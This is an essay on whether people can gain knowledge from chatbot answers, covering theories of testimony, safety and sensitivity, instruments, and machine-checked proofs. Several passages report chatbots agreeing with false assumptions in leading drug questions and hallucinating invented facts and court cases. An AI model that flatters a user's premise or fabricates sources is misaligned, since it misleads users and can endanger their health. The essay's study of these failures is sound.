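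People can still look for an explanation of the answer without judging the model's sincerity. If the chatbot recommends taking both medicines at night, the combination may be safe, or the chatbot may have just gone along with the question's assumption that it is. The user could then ask whether the medicines are safe together. If the chatbot now warns against the combination, the second explanation becomes much more likely.

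### Whether changing answers defeat default trust

Anti-reductionists need a reason to extend their presumption of trust to a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they see much of what people know from testimony as depending on membership in a community of knowers. It is doubtful that a chatbot belongs to such a community. If anti-reductionists extend the presumption anyway, they must say whether knowing that rewording a question can change the answer is a defeater every time someone consults a model.

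Whether evidence that a source makes mistakes is a defeater depends on how likely a mistake is, given what the hearer knows, and whether the hearer would notice the signs of one. The mere fact that the source makes mistakes isn't enough. Everyone knows that people misremember things, yet anti-reductionists still allow a traveller to believe a stranger's directions.

DuVall thinks both points count against models. A person's tone or expression can put a listener on guard, but a model's mistakes may come without warning unless the output is plainly bizarre. DuVall also suggests that choosing words by probability, as a model does, might always be a defeater. That seems too strong, because a method of producing statements gives a hearer reason for doubt only if it makes errors likely. The chatbot in the drug example chooses all its words this way but is right about 95% of the time on professionally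 worded drug questions.

The defeater more plausibly applies to some answers and not others, depending on what the user can see in the question. Someone who knows that models may go along with false assumptions, and whose question contains an assumption they haven't checked, has a specific reason to doubt the answer, while someone who asks a plain question about a well-known fact has much less reason. Asking again in different words can weaken the doubt if the answers agree, though a model can give the same wrong answer to every version. An anti-reductionist who accepts this view would be asking users to do some of the checking that reductionists demand.

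Lackey's position, which combines the two theories, adds that the hearer's environment must be suitable. In her example, Marvin asks a man called Alfred what city he is in, and Alfred truthfully says Smithville. Everyone else in the city would have lied, so Marvin was just lucky to have asked Alfred. DuVall compares this with consulting a language model, citing studies from 2023 to 2025 that found models unreliable on many topics. But a model's errors on one topic don't necessarily make it a bad source on another. Whether the user's environment is suitable depends on whether it includes every question people might ask the model or only questions like the user's.

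### Credible experts but not credible ordinary testifiers

In a master's thesis at Colorado State University, DuVall concludes that language models can be credible experts but not credible "standard testifiers", meaning ordinary non-expert sources. In the introduction, however, DuVall writes that people can trust a model as a standard testifier, but only if they put in a lot of work.

DuVall takes eleven signs of a credible expert from the philosophical literature and argues that a model could show eight of them, including a good track record, approval from established experts and the ability to teach. Skill in answering objections isn't one of the eight, because a model can always produce a reply, so a layperson can learn little from its readiness to answer. DuVall counts an expert with even one of the eleven signs as minimally credible. The claim is about what a model could achieve in a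 particular field, so a model that is an expert in organic chemistry may not be one in another subject.

Consistency is also among the eight. DuVall argues that a model can be consistent because it receives the earlier conversation and users can lower the temperature. But a low temperature doesn't make a model give the same answer to two wordings of a question, so DuVall overstates how consistent models are.

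DuVall suggests the verdict is split because the tests for expertise are mainly about results, while theories of testimony are also about how a source arrives at them. If two laboratories were equally accurate, but one did careful science and the other consulted a toy Magic 8-Ball, DuVall thinks people should trust the careful one more. Other possible explanations are that people don't give models the basic trust they give other people, and that the companies behind models have financial aims besides truth.

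The two verdicts also concern different situations. DuVall judges the expert at its best in a chosen field, but judges the standard testifier partly by how models perform across many topics. If a user knows that a model has a strong record on a certain kind of chemistry question, the user has a positive reason to believe its next answer of that kind. A reductionist who accepts Lackey's point about statements, and so doesn't require sincerity, could believe the model on those questions and withhold belief on others.

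### What the label changes

Calling an answer testimony affects whom the user may hold responsible for it. On the assurance view, the speaker has accepted that responsibility. Under Freiman's concept of AI-testimony, responsibility falls on the people and institutions behind the system. Bell can leave open who is responsible, because modelling a chatbot as a testifier doesn't make it one. Whether an answer counts as testimony also affects whether an anti-reductionist's presumption of trust can apply to it.

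The chatbot's answers are equally likely to be true whether people call them testimony, AI-testimony or readings from an instrument.

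## The view that models are reliable but unsafe sources

Pritchard accepts that a chatbot's answers are usually true but thinks that nobody should believe one just because the chatbot gave it. Pritchard's point that chatbots lack beliefs counts only against trusting a chatbot as people trust a person. The argument from safety also counts against relying on it as an instrument, because that argument depends on how easily the chatbot could have been wrong.

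### Safety, sensitivity and the lottery ticket

Philosophers introduced safety to explain why a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a clock that reads noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has a true belief and good reasons for it but doesn't know the time, because they would have formed a false belief if they had looked a few minutes earlier.

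A belief is safe if, formed on the same basis, it could not easily have been false. The basis is the way the person formed the belief, such as reading this clock. To make "easily" more exact, philosophers imagine other ways events could have gone, which they call possible worlds, and count a world as close if it is very similar to the actual one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three definitions:

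- Ernest Sosa's, from 1999, is that if the person were to believe the claim on this basis, the claim would be true. One close world in which the person believes it falsely makes the belief unsafe.
- Timothy Williamson's, from 2000, is that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Similar cases include believing a slightly different claim on a slightly different basis.
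- Pritchard's, from the late 2000s, is that a belief formed in the same way would be true in all the very close worlds and in most of the other nearby ones. It allows a few errors in worlds that are a little further away.

Williamson doesn't think anyone can apply the definition mechanically, because whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say the person knows.

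Robert Nozick proposed an older condition, sensitivity, in 1981. A belief is sensitive if, had it been false, the person would not have held it on the same basis. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, retells the example that led Nozick to mention the basis. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have hidden it from her and she would still have believed he was well. She still knows he is well, because if he had been ill she would not have formed her belief by looking at him.

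A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Comesaña describes leaving a glass of iced water outside at noon on a July day in Tucson and knowing, a couple of hours later, that the ice has melted. If by some freak it had not melted, Comesaña would still have believed it had. A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In a case from Alvin Goldman, Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to give her temperature correctly as 38 °C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. But in another close world the thermometer misleads her, so her belief is unsafe.

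A belief can be very likely to be true and still be unsafe, as lottery tickets show. Suppose a lottery sells ten million tickets and one wins. A woman who hasn't seen the result concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. She is 99.99999% likely to be right. Pritchard denies that she knows it, because only a few coloured balls had to fall differently for her ticket to win, and her belief would then have been false. Pritchard expects that people would be appalled if a friend tore up their ticket because it was so unlikely to win, and would say that the friend didn't know it was a losing ticket. If the woman instead reads the result in a respected newspaper, Pritchard holds that she does know, even if newspapers misprint results more often than once in ten million times, because they work hard to print the correct numbers and so could not easily get them wrong.

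### Pritchard's argument step by step

Pritchard's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Relying on a source is appropriate only if the source could not easily be wrong.
2. A person knows something only if the belief, formed on that basis, could not easily have been false.
3. A generative model's answers are usually true, but they could easily be false.
4. Therefore nobody should trust a model's word alone, and nobody gains knowledge by doing so.

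Pritchard supports the premise about reliance with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. He thinks no skydiver should trust it, despite its record. On this account, skydivers carry a reserve parachute, even though main parachutes rarely fail, because both could not easily fail together. In *AI and Bullshit*, Pritchard adds a less dramatic example, an alarm clock that works 99% of the time but occasionally fails to ring for no apparent reason. Someone with an important interview the next morning shouldn't rely on it.

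The parachute is a less convincing example than the lottery ticket, because a 1% chance of death is a good enough reason not to jump. A second parachute might also fail 1% of the time, but only when one careless employee has packed it. On most days it would not be close to failing. A skydiver who doesn't know who packed it has as much reason to refuse it as the flawed one. When people decide whether to rely on something, they may therefore care more about the odds and the stakes than about how close it came to failing. The lottery ticket gives the premise about knowledge better support, because it separates the odds from safety.

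Pritchard supports the premise about models mainly by pointing to hallucinations, in which a model presents invented facts, or even invented sources, as real. Models are accurate by default because they imitate expert answers, but Pritchard thinks that nothing in this process prevents equally fluent false answers, and that the errors occur where people don't expect them.

The conclusion applies only to people who believe a claim solely because a model produced it. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with a model's help if they have independent support. A user who looks for errors and checks the answer has a different basis for the belief, and that basis may be safe. The check works like the reserve parachute. If the user in the drug example also asks a pharmacist, they will end up with a false belief only if the pharmacist also makes a mistake or fails to correct the chatbot's.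 Pritchard also allows that developers might one day remove the faults that make models unsafe, and that people could then trust models as they trust other objects.

### Three tests of "could easily have been false"

Nobody can visit a possible world, and asking a person the same question twice is a poor substitute because people remember what they said. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, observe that models are easier to study in this respect. Testers can put each version of a question to the model in a new session, so that no answer affects the next. They can therefore try out many of the nearby cases that philosophers only imagine. Three tests are useful:

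- **Rerun:** give the model exactly the same prompt again.
- **Rewording:** ask the same question in different words.
- **Similar question:** ask about something slightly different, such as another medicine of the same type.

An answer fails one of these tests if the model too often gets the new version wrong.

Sosa's definition is too narrow for the tests to be useful. Whether two medicines interact is a stable fact. If the chatbot had wrongly called them harmless, the user would have formed a different belief, but the belief that they are dangerous would still be true. That belief therefore counts as safe under Sosa's definition, however erratic the chatbot is. The same problem arises in arithmetic. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40 may end up believing the first, which could not have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of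 Philosophy explains that Williamson and Pritchard can deny that this person knows the answer, because they also consider whether the same method could easily have produced a false belief in a different claim. Pritchard's argument about chatbots depends on this broader kind of safety.

The following invented results show how one answer can pass a test that another fails. All three answers are correct.

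| The chatbot's answer | Right in 20 reruns | Right in 20 rewordings | Right on 20 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning about a famous drug interaction | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| A warning about a less famous one, after a neutral question | 20 | 11 | 18 |
| A dose that takes one difficult step to calculate | 13 | 13 | 19 |

The chatbot has learned the famous interaction so well that it gives the same answer however the user words the question, but it often gets obscure drugs wrong. It gets the less famous interaction wrong when the new wording contains a false assumption. It does well on similar questions because the testers asked those neutrally too. It calculates the difficult dose correctly only about two times in three, although it can work out most other doses.

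A user can presumably learn about the famous interaction from this chatbot even though it gets obscure ones wrong, just as people learn from friends who would be wrong about harder questions on the same subject. Mistakes on similar questions seem to matter more when the user can't tell which questions are hard.

Vardi and Sedoc ran tests of this kind on real models. They wrote 100 prompts on 22 topics, each asking the model to recommend one of two options. They reran each prompt ten times, then changed its form without changing the decision, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which was worse instead of which was better. They also asked about narrower situations, then about broader or related ones. If the original question was about managers, for example, a narrower one might be about HR managers and a broader one about all employees.

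OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol changed its recommendation on 25 of the 100 prompts when the testers reran or reworded them. On another 26, it kept its recommendation through those tests but changed it when they narrowed the situation. On 13 it changed only for broader or related situations, and on the remaining 36 it never changed. The much smaller llama-3.1-8b failed the reruns or rewordings on 81 prompts and passed every test on 15. When asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one, two models gave their confidence as 100% and then failed both the reruns and the rewordings.

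None of these prompts had a correct answer that the testers could look up, so the experiment measured how stable the answers were, not whether they were true. A model that always gave the same bad advice would have passed every test. A model can also be right to change its answer, since a laptop might suit most students while a tablet suits a particular group. For factual questions, testers have to score whether each new answer is true, as in the invented table.

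The rerun test also raises a difficulty for Pritchard's use of the lottery. A model normally picks its words partly at random, so each answer is the result of a draw. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 9,999 of 10,000 reruns. If the lottery belief is unsafe because a few balls could have fallen differently, the model's answer looks unsafe too, because a few random numbers could have come out differently. But treating every possible error as a close possibility would leave people knowing very little. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sixty golfers play the same hole, and we readily say that someone knows they won't all score a hole-in-one, although there is some chance that they will.

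Williamson responds to such cases by denying that safety is a matter of low probability. Pritchard could say something similar, but he would then have to explain why a model's rare bad draw is a close possibility while a newspaper's rare misprint is a remote one. The difference may be that the newspaper has editors who look for misprints. If so, a source is safe because something would catch its errors, and developers can add such a check to a model.

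### Sensitivity with numbers

One worry about the drug example, a worry about sensitivity, is that the chatbot would have gone along with the user's assumption even if it had been false. *Sensitivity and Closure* (Roush 2012) restates the sensitivity condition in terms of probabilities. A person tracks a claim if they would probably not believe it given that it is false, and would probably believe it given that it is true. How high these probabilities must be depends on how serious each kind of error is for whoever is judging whether the person knows. Someone judging beliefs about dangerous drugs could set a high standard for avoiding false reassurance.

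Roush's conditions are about a person's beliefs, but they also apply to a user who believes whatever a model says. Suppose that testers give a chatbot many claims of the form "these two medicines are safe together" and ask whether each is true. In this invented case, the chatbot says yes to 95% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones. If a claim is as likely to be true as false before the user asks, then after a yes the probability that it is true is

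0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.08) ≈ 0.92.

In whole numbers, if the chatbot is asked about 100 true claims and 100 false ones, it answers yes 103 times, and 95 of those answers are right.

Now suppose the testers word each question so that it assumes the claim is true, and the chatbot answers yes to 45% of the false claims and, as before, to 95% of the true ones. It now answers yes 140 times, and 95 of those answers (about 68%) are right. The leading wording has made a yes much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Testers who tried only true claims would miss this, because the chatbot gets 95% of those right with either wording.

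The result also depends on how many of the claims are true. If only one in five of the drug pairs that users ask about is safe, a yes to a neutral question raises the probability that a pair is safe from 20% to about 75%. A yes to a leading question raises it only to about 35%, so a user who believed that answer would be wrong more often than right.

Roush prefers probabilities partly because similarity is a poor guide to which possibilities matter. In one possible world, a tiny cosmic ray vaporises a tree and then sits in its place, looking exactly like it. That world is much more similar to the actual one than a world in which landscapers have dug up the tree and driven it away. But someone looking at a tree can know that it is there without ruling out the cosmic ray, because that possibility is so improbable. On Roush's approach, testers don't have to decide which worlds are close, but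 they still have to decide which claims and wordings to include when they measure the two rates. Those rates may be quite different for a user with an unusual question.

### Whether human experts are any safer

Human experts also make mistakes, so Pritchard needs to explain why people can learn from an expert's word but not from a model's. Pritchard argues that experts' and models' errors have different sources. Confused experts are still trying to get things right, and lying experts are saying what they think is false, but a hallucinating model is doing neither. Pritchard borrows the historian Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference" for this, and cites as evidence that models usually withdraw a false claim as soon as a user challenges it.

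That evidence is weak. In the legal case that Magnus discusses, ChatGPT stood by its invented court cases when the lawyer questioned them. And withdrawing a claim under pressure would show indifference to the truth only if the model gave up true claims as readily as false ones. Pritchard now has doubts about the word "indifference" too, so the only part of the explanation left is that a model has no contact of its own with the world.

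Safety depends on how easily an error could happen, whatever its cause. An exhausted pharmacist who cares about the truth could easily give bad advice, while a thermometer may be safe even though it can't care about the truth. A model's indifference to the truth might explain why it makes errors, but it can't show that a particular answer could easily have been wrong. Testers need to check that for the kind of question being asked.

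Pritchard's other evidence is that models can describe one image correctly and then fail on another that looks identical to a human eye. The source, a 2019 study by Su, Vargas and Sakurai called *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, is a poor guide to current chatbots. It tested image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories and do not generate text. Su and colleagues also used a search procedure to find a one-pixel change that would cause a mistake. The altered picture is extremely similar to the original, but, like Roush's cosmic ray, it is very unlikely to occur unless somebody is trying to fool the system. The effect of ordinary rewording, which Faghih and colleagues measured, is better evidence for Pritchard's premise, because users routinely reword questions without trying to fool the model.

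### How the verdict depends on the basis

Suppose the user happens to ask a neutral question, gets a correct warning about the two medicines and believes it. The user nearly asked the leading version and would have received a false answer. Whether the belief is safe depends on how we describe its basis. If the basis is "asking this chatbot", the user could easily have formed a false belief on the same basis. If it is "asking this chatbot a neutral question about two common medicines", the leading version belongs to a different basis and doesn't count against the belief's safety.

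Madison, in *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony*, uses Pritchard's distinction between evidential and veritic luck. Someone who happens to notice a poster for a play reading has evidential luck. They are lucky to have the evidence, but they can still know about the reading because the poster is reliable. If a broken printer put a random date on the poster and the date happened to be right, anyone who believes it has veritic luck. They are lucky that their belief is true at all, which rules out knowledge. If the basis for a chatbot user's belief includes the wording of the question, a user who asked a neutral question resembles the person who happened to notice a reliable poster. If the basis is just asking the chatbot, the user is more like someone who read the randomly dated one.

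There is good reason to describe a basis in some detail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who looks at a pencil on a desk and then walks backwards until it is only a blur. If looking at the pencil counted as the same basis at every distance, the person would not know it was there even when standing beside the desk, because that basis leads to mistakes from across the room. Williamson therefore counts looking from close up and from far away as different bases.

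Nozick would object that two bases count as different only if the person can tell them apart. Someone who steps back from a pencil can see it blur, but most users don't know which wordings make a chatbot more likely to give a wrong answer. Pritchard can't easily make this objection, because he has argued against Nozick's restriction on the grounds that people are often mistaken about how they formed a belief. If a basis can depend on facts that the person is unaware of, it is unclear why "trusting generative AI" should be a single basis rather than many, some of them safe. Pritchard's conclusion would then hold for only some uses of a chatbot.

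However, a very detailed description of the basis for an answer can make the safety condition trivial. If the basis is giving this exact prompt to this exact model with the same random numbers, the model gives the same answer every time, so any true answer is safe. Anyone who defends chatbots as safe sources has to find a description that is neither too broad nor too detailed and justify choosing it, which is the generality problem in another form.

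### Safe beliefs from unsafe testimony

Pritchard assumes that an unsafe source can't give a safe belief to someone who merely trusts it. Goldberg's *Testimonial knowledge through unsafe testimony* (2005) offers a possible counterexample, which Madison discusses at length. Frank pours away his leftover milk every morning but keeps the empty carton in the fridge until noon. One morning he forgets to. His sister Mary, who is visiting, sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. She is right, though on almost any other day she would have been wrong. But Frank is in the room and would have corrected her at once if he had emptied the carton. Goldberg concludes that Mary's statement is unsafe while Sonny's belief is safe.

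Jennifer Lackey replies that Sonny's belief is unsafe when he first forms it, because it then depends on Mary alone. If it becomes safe a few seconds later, that is because of Frank, and the belief no longer rests only on Mary's testimony. Madison thinks Frank's presence can make both Mary's statement and Sonny's belief safe. Since Frank is listening while Mary speaks, a false statement from her would soon have been corrected. On this view, Frank is part of the basis for both.

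Charlie Pelling's *Testimony, testimonial belief, and safety* gives a different example. A farmer called Fred hears a rustle and shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land." An animal could easily have made the noise, but it was Randy. Fred's land stretches much further than his voice carries, so if Randy can hear him, Randy must be trespassing. Pelling argues that Randy's belief is safe even though Fred's statement was not. Madison answers that the belief is safe only if we hold fixed where the two men are and how loudly Fred shouts. If the belief is based on the words alone, it is not safe, because Fred could have shouted them near the edge of his land and Randy could have heard them from next door. Madison concludes that nobody can get a safe belief from unsafe testimony alone.

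Madison's conclusion supports Pritchard's, but the cases also suggest how a chatbot user could have a safe belief without personally checking anything. A developer could add software that compares each answer about medicines with a drug database and blocks those that conflict with it. Like Frank, the software would do nothing visible when the answer was right. A user who didn't know about it could still form safe beliefs, provided the database was good and the check finished before the answer appeared. If the check ran afterwards, Lackey's point about timing would apply, and the user might already have taken the medicines.

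Pritchard could accept this, because the belief would then have support beyond the model. But the support would come from the arrangement as a whole rather than from anything the user did. Two people could trust the same model in the same way, but only the one whose app included the check would have a safe belief.

Background knowledge can also make it safe to believe an unsafe source, as another of Pelling's cases shows. John phones to say that he can see a red barn. The area is full of fake barns, which were red until yesterday, so John could easily have been wrong. The person he calls knows that someone has repainted all the fakes blue, and can therefore safely believe him. Similarly, a user who knows that a chatbot goes wrong mainly on leading questions could ask a neutral one and have good reason to believe the answer. The user would have to learn this from testing, since the chatbot's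 answers don't reveal it.

### Whether knowledge needs safety

Some philosophers reject the premise that knowledge requires safety. Comesaña's best-known counterexample involves testimony, and the chapter *Safety* in *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge* examines it. A guest on the way to a Halloween party asks Judy for directions at a crossroads, where the host has stationed her. She truthfully says that the party is down the left-hand road. The host wants to avoid Michael, and has told Judy to give him the same directions if she sees him and then phone the host, who will move the party to another house. The guest nearly came dressed as Michael, in which case Judy would have mistaken the guest for him and phoned the host, and her directions would have turned out false. The guest's belief is therefore unsafe, but the guest still seems to know where the party is.

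Someone who thinks that knowledge requires safety could reply that asking Judy while dressed as Michael is a different basis for belief. But a defender of chatbots could likewise say that asking a leading question is a different basis from asking a neutral one. Accepting the reply for Judy but rejecting it for the chatbot would be hard without a principle for telling bases apart. In *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, Vandenburgh also denies that knowledge requires safety as philosophers usually define it, and instead proposes a condition based on how the evidence is causally related to the facts.

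Sosa gave up the requirement too. In one of Sosa's examples, a person sees a red surface in white light, but a practical joker who controls the display could just as easily have shown a white surface in red light. Sosa thinks it plausible that the person knows the surface is red. As Comesaña interprets Sosa's later view, knowledge must come from a competence, a stable disposition to form beliefs that would not easily produce a false belief in the conditions normal for its use. Good eyesight is a competence even though it fails under trick lighting. If chatbots are similar, an answer to a neutral question could be a source of knowledge even though a leading question would have produced a false answer, as long as neutral questions are among the conditions in which the chatbot works properly.

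## The view that models are instruments with a working range

Instruments work well in some conditions and badly in others. A clinical thermometer that covers 32 to 42 °C can be good for patients even though it is useless in an oven. Someone who regards chatbots as instruments can likewise rely on an answer if the question falls within the conditions under which testers have found the model accurate, but not otherwise.

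### What someone reading a gauge needs to know

In 2006 Ernest Sosa proposed conditions for justified belief based on an instrument. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, explains that the instrument must be reliable in the user's situation, and that the user needs a non-arbitrary reason to assume that it is. A run of good results can provide this reason, and so can other people's word that the instrument works, which is how most people come to trust thermometers. Reductionists about testimony would want reasons that don't rest on more testimony, but Sosa's condition would let a patient rely on published tests of a chatbot without repeating them.

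Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, since even atomic clocks only approximate the standard second. If reliability required perfect accuracy, no instrument would be reliable and nobody could learn the time from a clock. Iizuka replies that people interpret what they read. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally believes only that it is about 1:55. Iizuka keeps a clock at home ten minutes fast, and when it shows 1:55, Iizuka knows it is about 1:45. But a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast would be useless.

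Iizuka concludes that an instrument must be stable, meaning that its output has a constant relation to the facts. The user must also have good grounds for believing that it is stable, and a reliable way of turning its output into a belief.

People can treat language in this way too. ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese words for losing a contest or a lawsuit. A philosopher who has noticed the pattern can substitute the right word. In Iizuka's terms, this philosopher regards ChatGPT as an instrument, while someone who takes the translation at face value regards ChatGPT as a testifier. Iizuka thinks chatbots are better suited than people to being treated as instruments, because users can try many small variations on a question without being rude and can share the quirks they find with millions of others who use the same service.

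The fast clock is easy to correct because its error is always the same. In the invented drug test, the chatbot may get the same questions with false assumptions wrong nearly every time. Those errors are stable too, but a patient who doesn't know which questions they affect can't correct for them. A pharmacist who knew that the chatbot tends to go along with mistaken assumptions might be able to.

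Iizuka also works out how far users could get by taking answers at face value but ignoring those that seem wrong. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's answers that are true, and *b* the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, whether it is true or false. The user believes a true answer with probability *b* and a false one with probability 1 − *b*. The share of true answers among those the user believes is then

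*ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If 60% of the answers are true and the user judges 90% of them correctly, about 93% of the answers the user believes will be true. Iizuka doesn't claim that real users judge this accurately.

The formula assumes that users are equally good at accepting true answers and rejecting false ones, which is doubtful in the drug example. Suppose the user believes 80% of the answers that go along with the mistaken assumption but only 60% of those that correct it. The chatbot answers 55 out of 100 such questions correctly, and the user believes 33 of those answers. The user also believes 36 of the 45 wrong ones. Only 48% of the answers the user believes are then true, compared with 55% for someone who believes every answer.

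### Relying on a computation nobody can follow

Engineers can explain why a thermometer works, but nobody can follow all the steps by which a language model produces an answer. Scientists already face a similar problem with large computer simulations. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, according to which a scientist may believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though no human could check every step. They describe four sources of evidence for its reliability:

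- Verification and validation: researchers check that the program solves its equations properly and compare its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether the results survive changes to the model's assumptions.
- The record of earlier successes and failures with similar simulations.
- The knowledge of the experts who build and use them.

Testers can gather similar evidence about a chatbot, for example by asking a question in several wordings, which is a kind of robustness analysis. But a simulation of a bridge contains equations that engineers chose because they describe bridges, so engineers have some reason to expect good results for a bridge they haven't tested. A chatbot's developers didn't write equations for drug interactions, so test results matter more for a chatbot.

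A chatbot also does many more jobs than most instruments. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, classify language models as multifunctional cognitive artefacts, objects that help people perform mental tasks. They use Grindrod's term "computational beliefs" for beliefs that people form from the output of machine learning, and treat these as a kind of instrumental belief. A single model can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions about history. Since a good record in translation is little evidence of accuracy in medicine, a chatbot would need a separate working range for each job.

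Heersmink and colleagues see two obstacles to matching trust to a model's trustworthiness. Most users don't know what the training data contained or how the model turns it into answers. The model's fluent, conversational manner also encourages users to treat it as a person and trust it more. We can still regard chatbots as instruments, but these obstacles make a chatbot's working range harder to learn through ordinary use than a thermometer's.

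### Assessing the whole arrangement

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Brett Reynolds argues that we should assess the whole arrangement of model, prompts, records, tools and checks, not the model alone. A pharmacist who reviews a chatbot's answers and can block them is part of the arrangement. A drug database that the software never consults is not part of it, because nothing in the database can change the answer.

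Reynolds then distinguishes two ways in which facts can affect an answer. The first is through training. Scientists and editors have already corrected much of the text that models learn from, by repeating measurements and fixing mistakes, and a model can benefit from those corrections. It can also pick up the patterns of propaganda, which its writers revised to be persuasive rather than true. New discoveries can't affect the model this way once training ends. Even training a model against an automatic arithmetic checker doesn't enable it to determine whether today's sales figure is right.

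The second way is live correction, in which current evidence can still change the answer. Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory might report this after a calibrated test, or a model might write it because such numbers are common in lab reports. The sentence could be true in both cases, but a different amount of lead would have changed only the laboratory's number.

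According to Reynolds, an arrangement needs five features, at least to some degree, before it can detect and repair a new error:

- Target access: the relevant facts can reach it.
- Detectability: it can register a mismatch between its output and some standard.
- Independence: the check doesn't just repeat the original error.
- Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to guide a correction.
- Uptake: the arrangement can make the correction in time.

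Reynolds imagines a thermometer connected to a separate monitor that raises an alarm whenever the readings drift. If the staff ignore every alarm, the arrangement has the first four features but not the fifth, so it can't correct the readings.

An accuracy score doesn't directly measure whether a model's answers will stay correct when the facts change. A model might answer nearly all of today's drug questions correctly from what it learned in training, then keep recommending a medicine after a regulator withdraws it. Another system with the same score and a live connection to the regulator's records could change its answer.

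### Predictions about records and measurements

Reynolds predicts that each addition to a model will help only with questions that need what it supplies. To test this, Reynolds proposes giving a medical model two additions, retrieval and a measurement tool, and trying each on two sets of questions. Retrieval means searching outside documents and putting the relevant passages into the model's input. The predictions are as follows, with invented examples of the questions:

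| Question | With retrieval | With a measurement tool |
|---|---|---|
| What dose does the current guideline recommend? | Large improvement | Little change |
| What is this patient's blood pressure now? | Little change | Large improvement |

If retrieval alone helped equally with both sets, that would count against the theory. Reynolds also expects that sampling several answers and choosing the most common one will help a model reason consistently but won't supply missing facts. A camera should help a model more with recognising objects than with exact measurements. A model that relies on training text alone should do well where there is plenty of stable text and badly on recent events, obscure sources and exact quotations.

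These are predictions, and *Grounding Without Corrective Control* does not test them on a real system. Reynolds ran the proposed analysis only on simulated data, to see whether it could recover differences built into the simulation. In one simulated case, noisy measurements made the theory useless in practice even though it correctly explained how the errors arose. Reynolds also cites a 2021 study by Shuster and colleagues in which retrieval reduced hallucination in conversation, but notes that this is evidence only about access to records.

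One anecdote from Heersmink and colleagues fits the predictions poorly. In March 2023 one of them asked Google and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and Google answered 1503 while ChatGPT answered 1802. Few dates in art history appear in more text, so a model without retrieval should have got it roughly right. The error shows that inferring a working range from theory without testing it is risky, though a single answer from an early chatbot can't refute a claim about averages.

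Even a successful test of the table wouldn't establish the whole theory, because Reynolds accepts that someone could predict the same pattern just by asking which information each question needs. The theory's distinctive claim is that two arrangements with the same information will differ in accuracy if one has a more independent check. Reynolds suggests testing this with two checkers that are equally accurate on their own, one related to the original model and one trained separately. The second should catch more of the model's errors because it is less likely to make the same ones.

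### A case from mathematics

Reynolds contrasts mathematics with medicine, because a formal check can correct a proof without measuring anything in the world. A recent release of mathematical results shows the value of such a check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will turn up.

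About 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such checks.

A reader of a paper without Lean code must either check the argument or rely on the model and anyone else who has checked it. No mathematician can personally verify every result, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the roughly 400 papers without code, because nobody could have examined them all in a day.

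With a complete machine-checked proof, the reader no longer has to trust the model's reasoning. In the proof assistant Lean, a program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. The wording of the prompt doesn't matter, nor does whether the model would have failed on another run. The reader relies instead on the formal statement of the theorem and on the checker.

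The formal statement must mean the same as the theorem in the paper. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The attempt uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

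Some of OpenAI's code proves less than the papers do. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would think the check covered more than it did.

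Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The author thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a garbled version would probably have been false and therefore impossible to prove.

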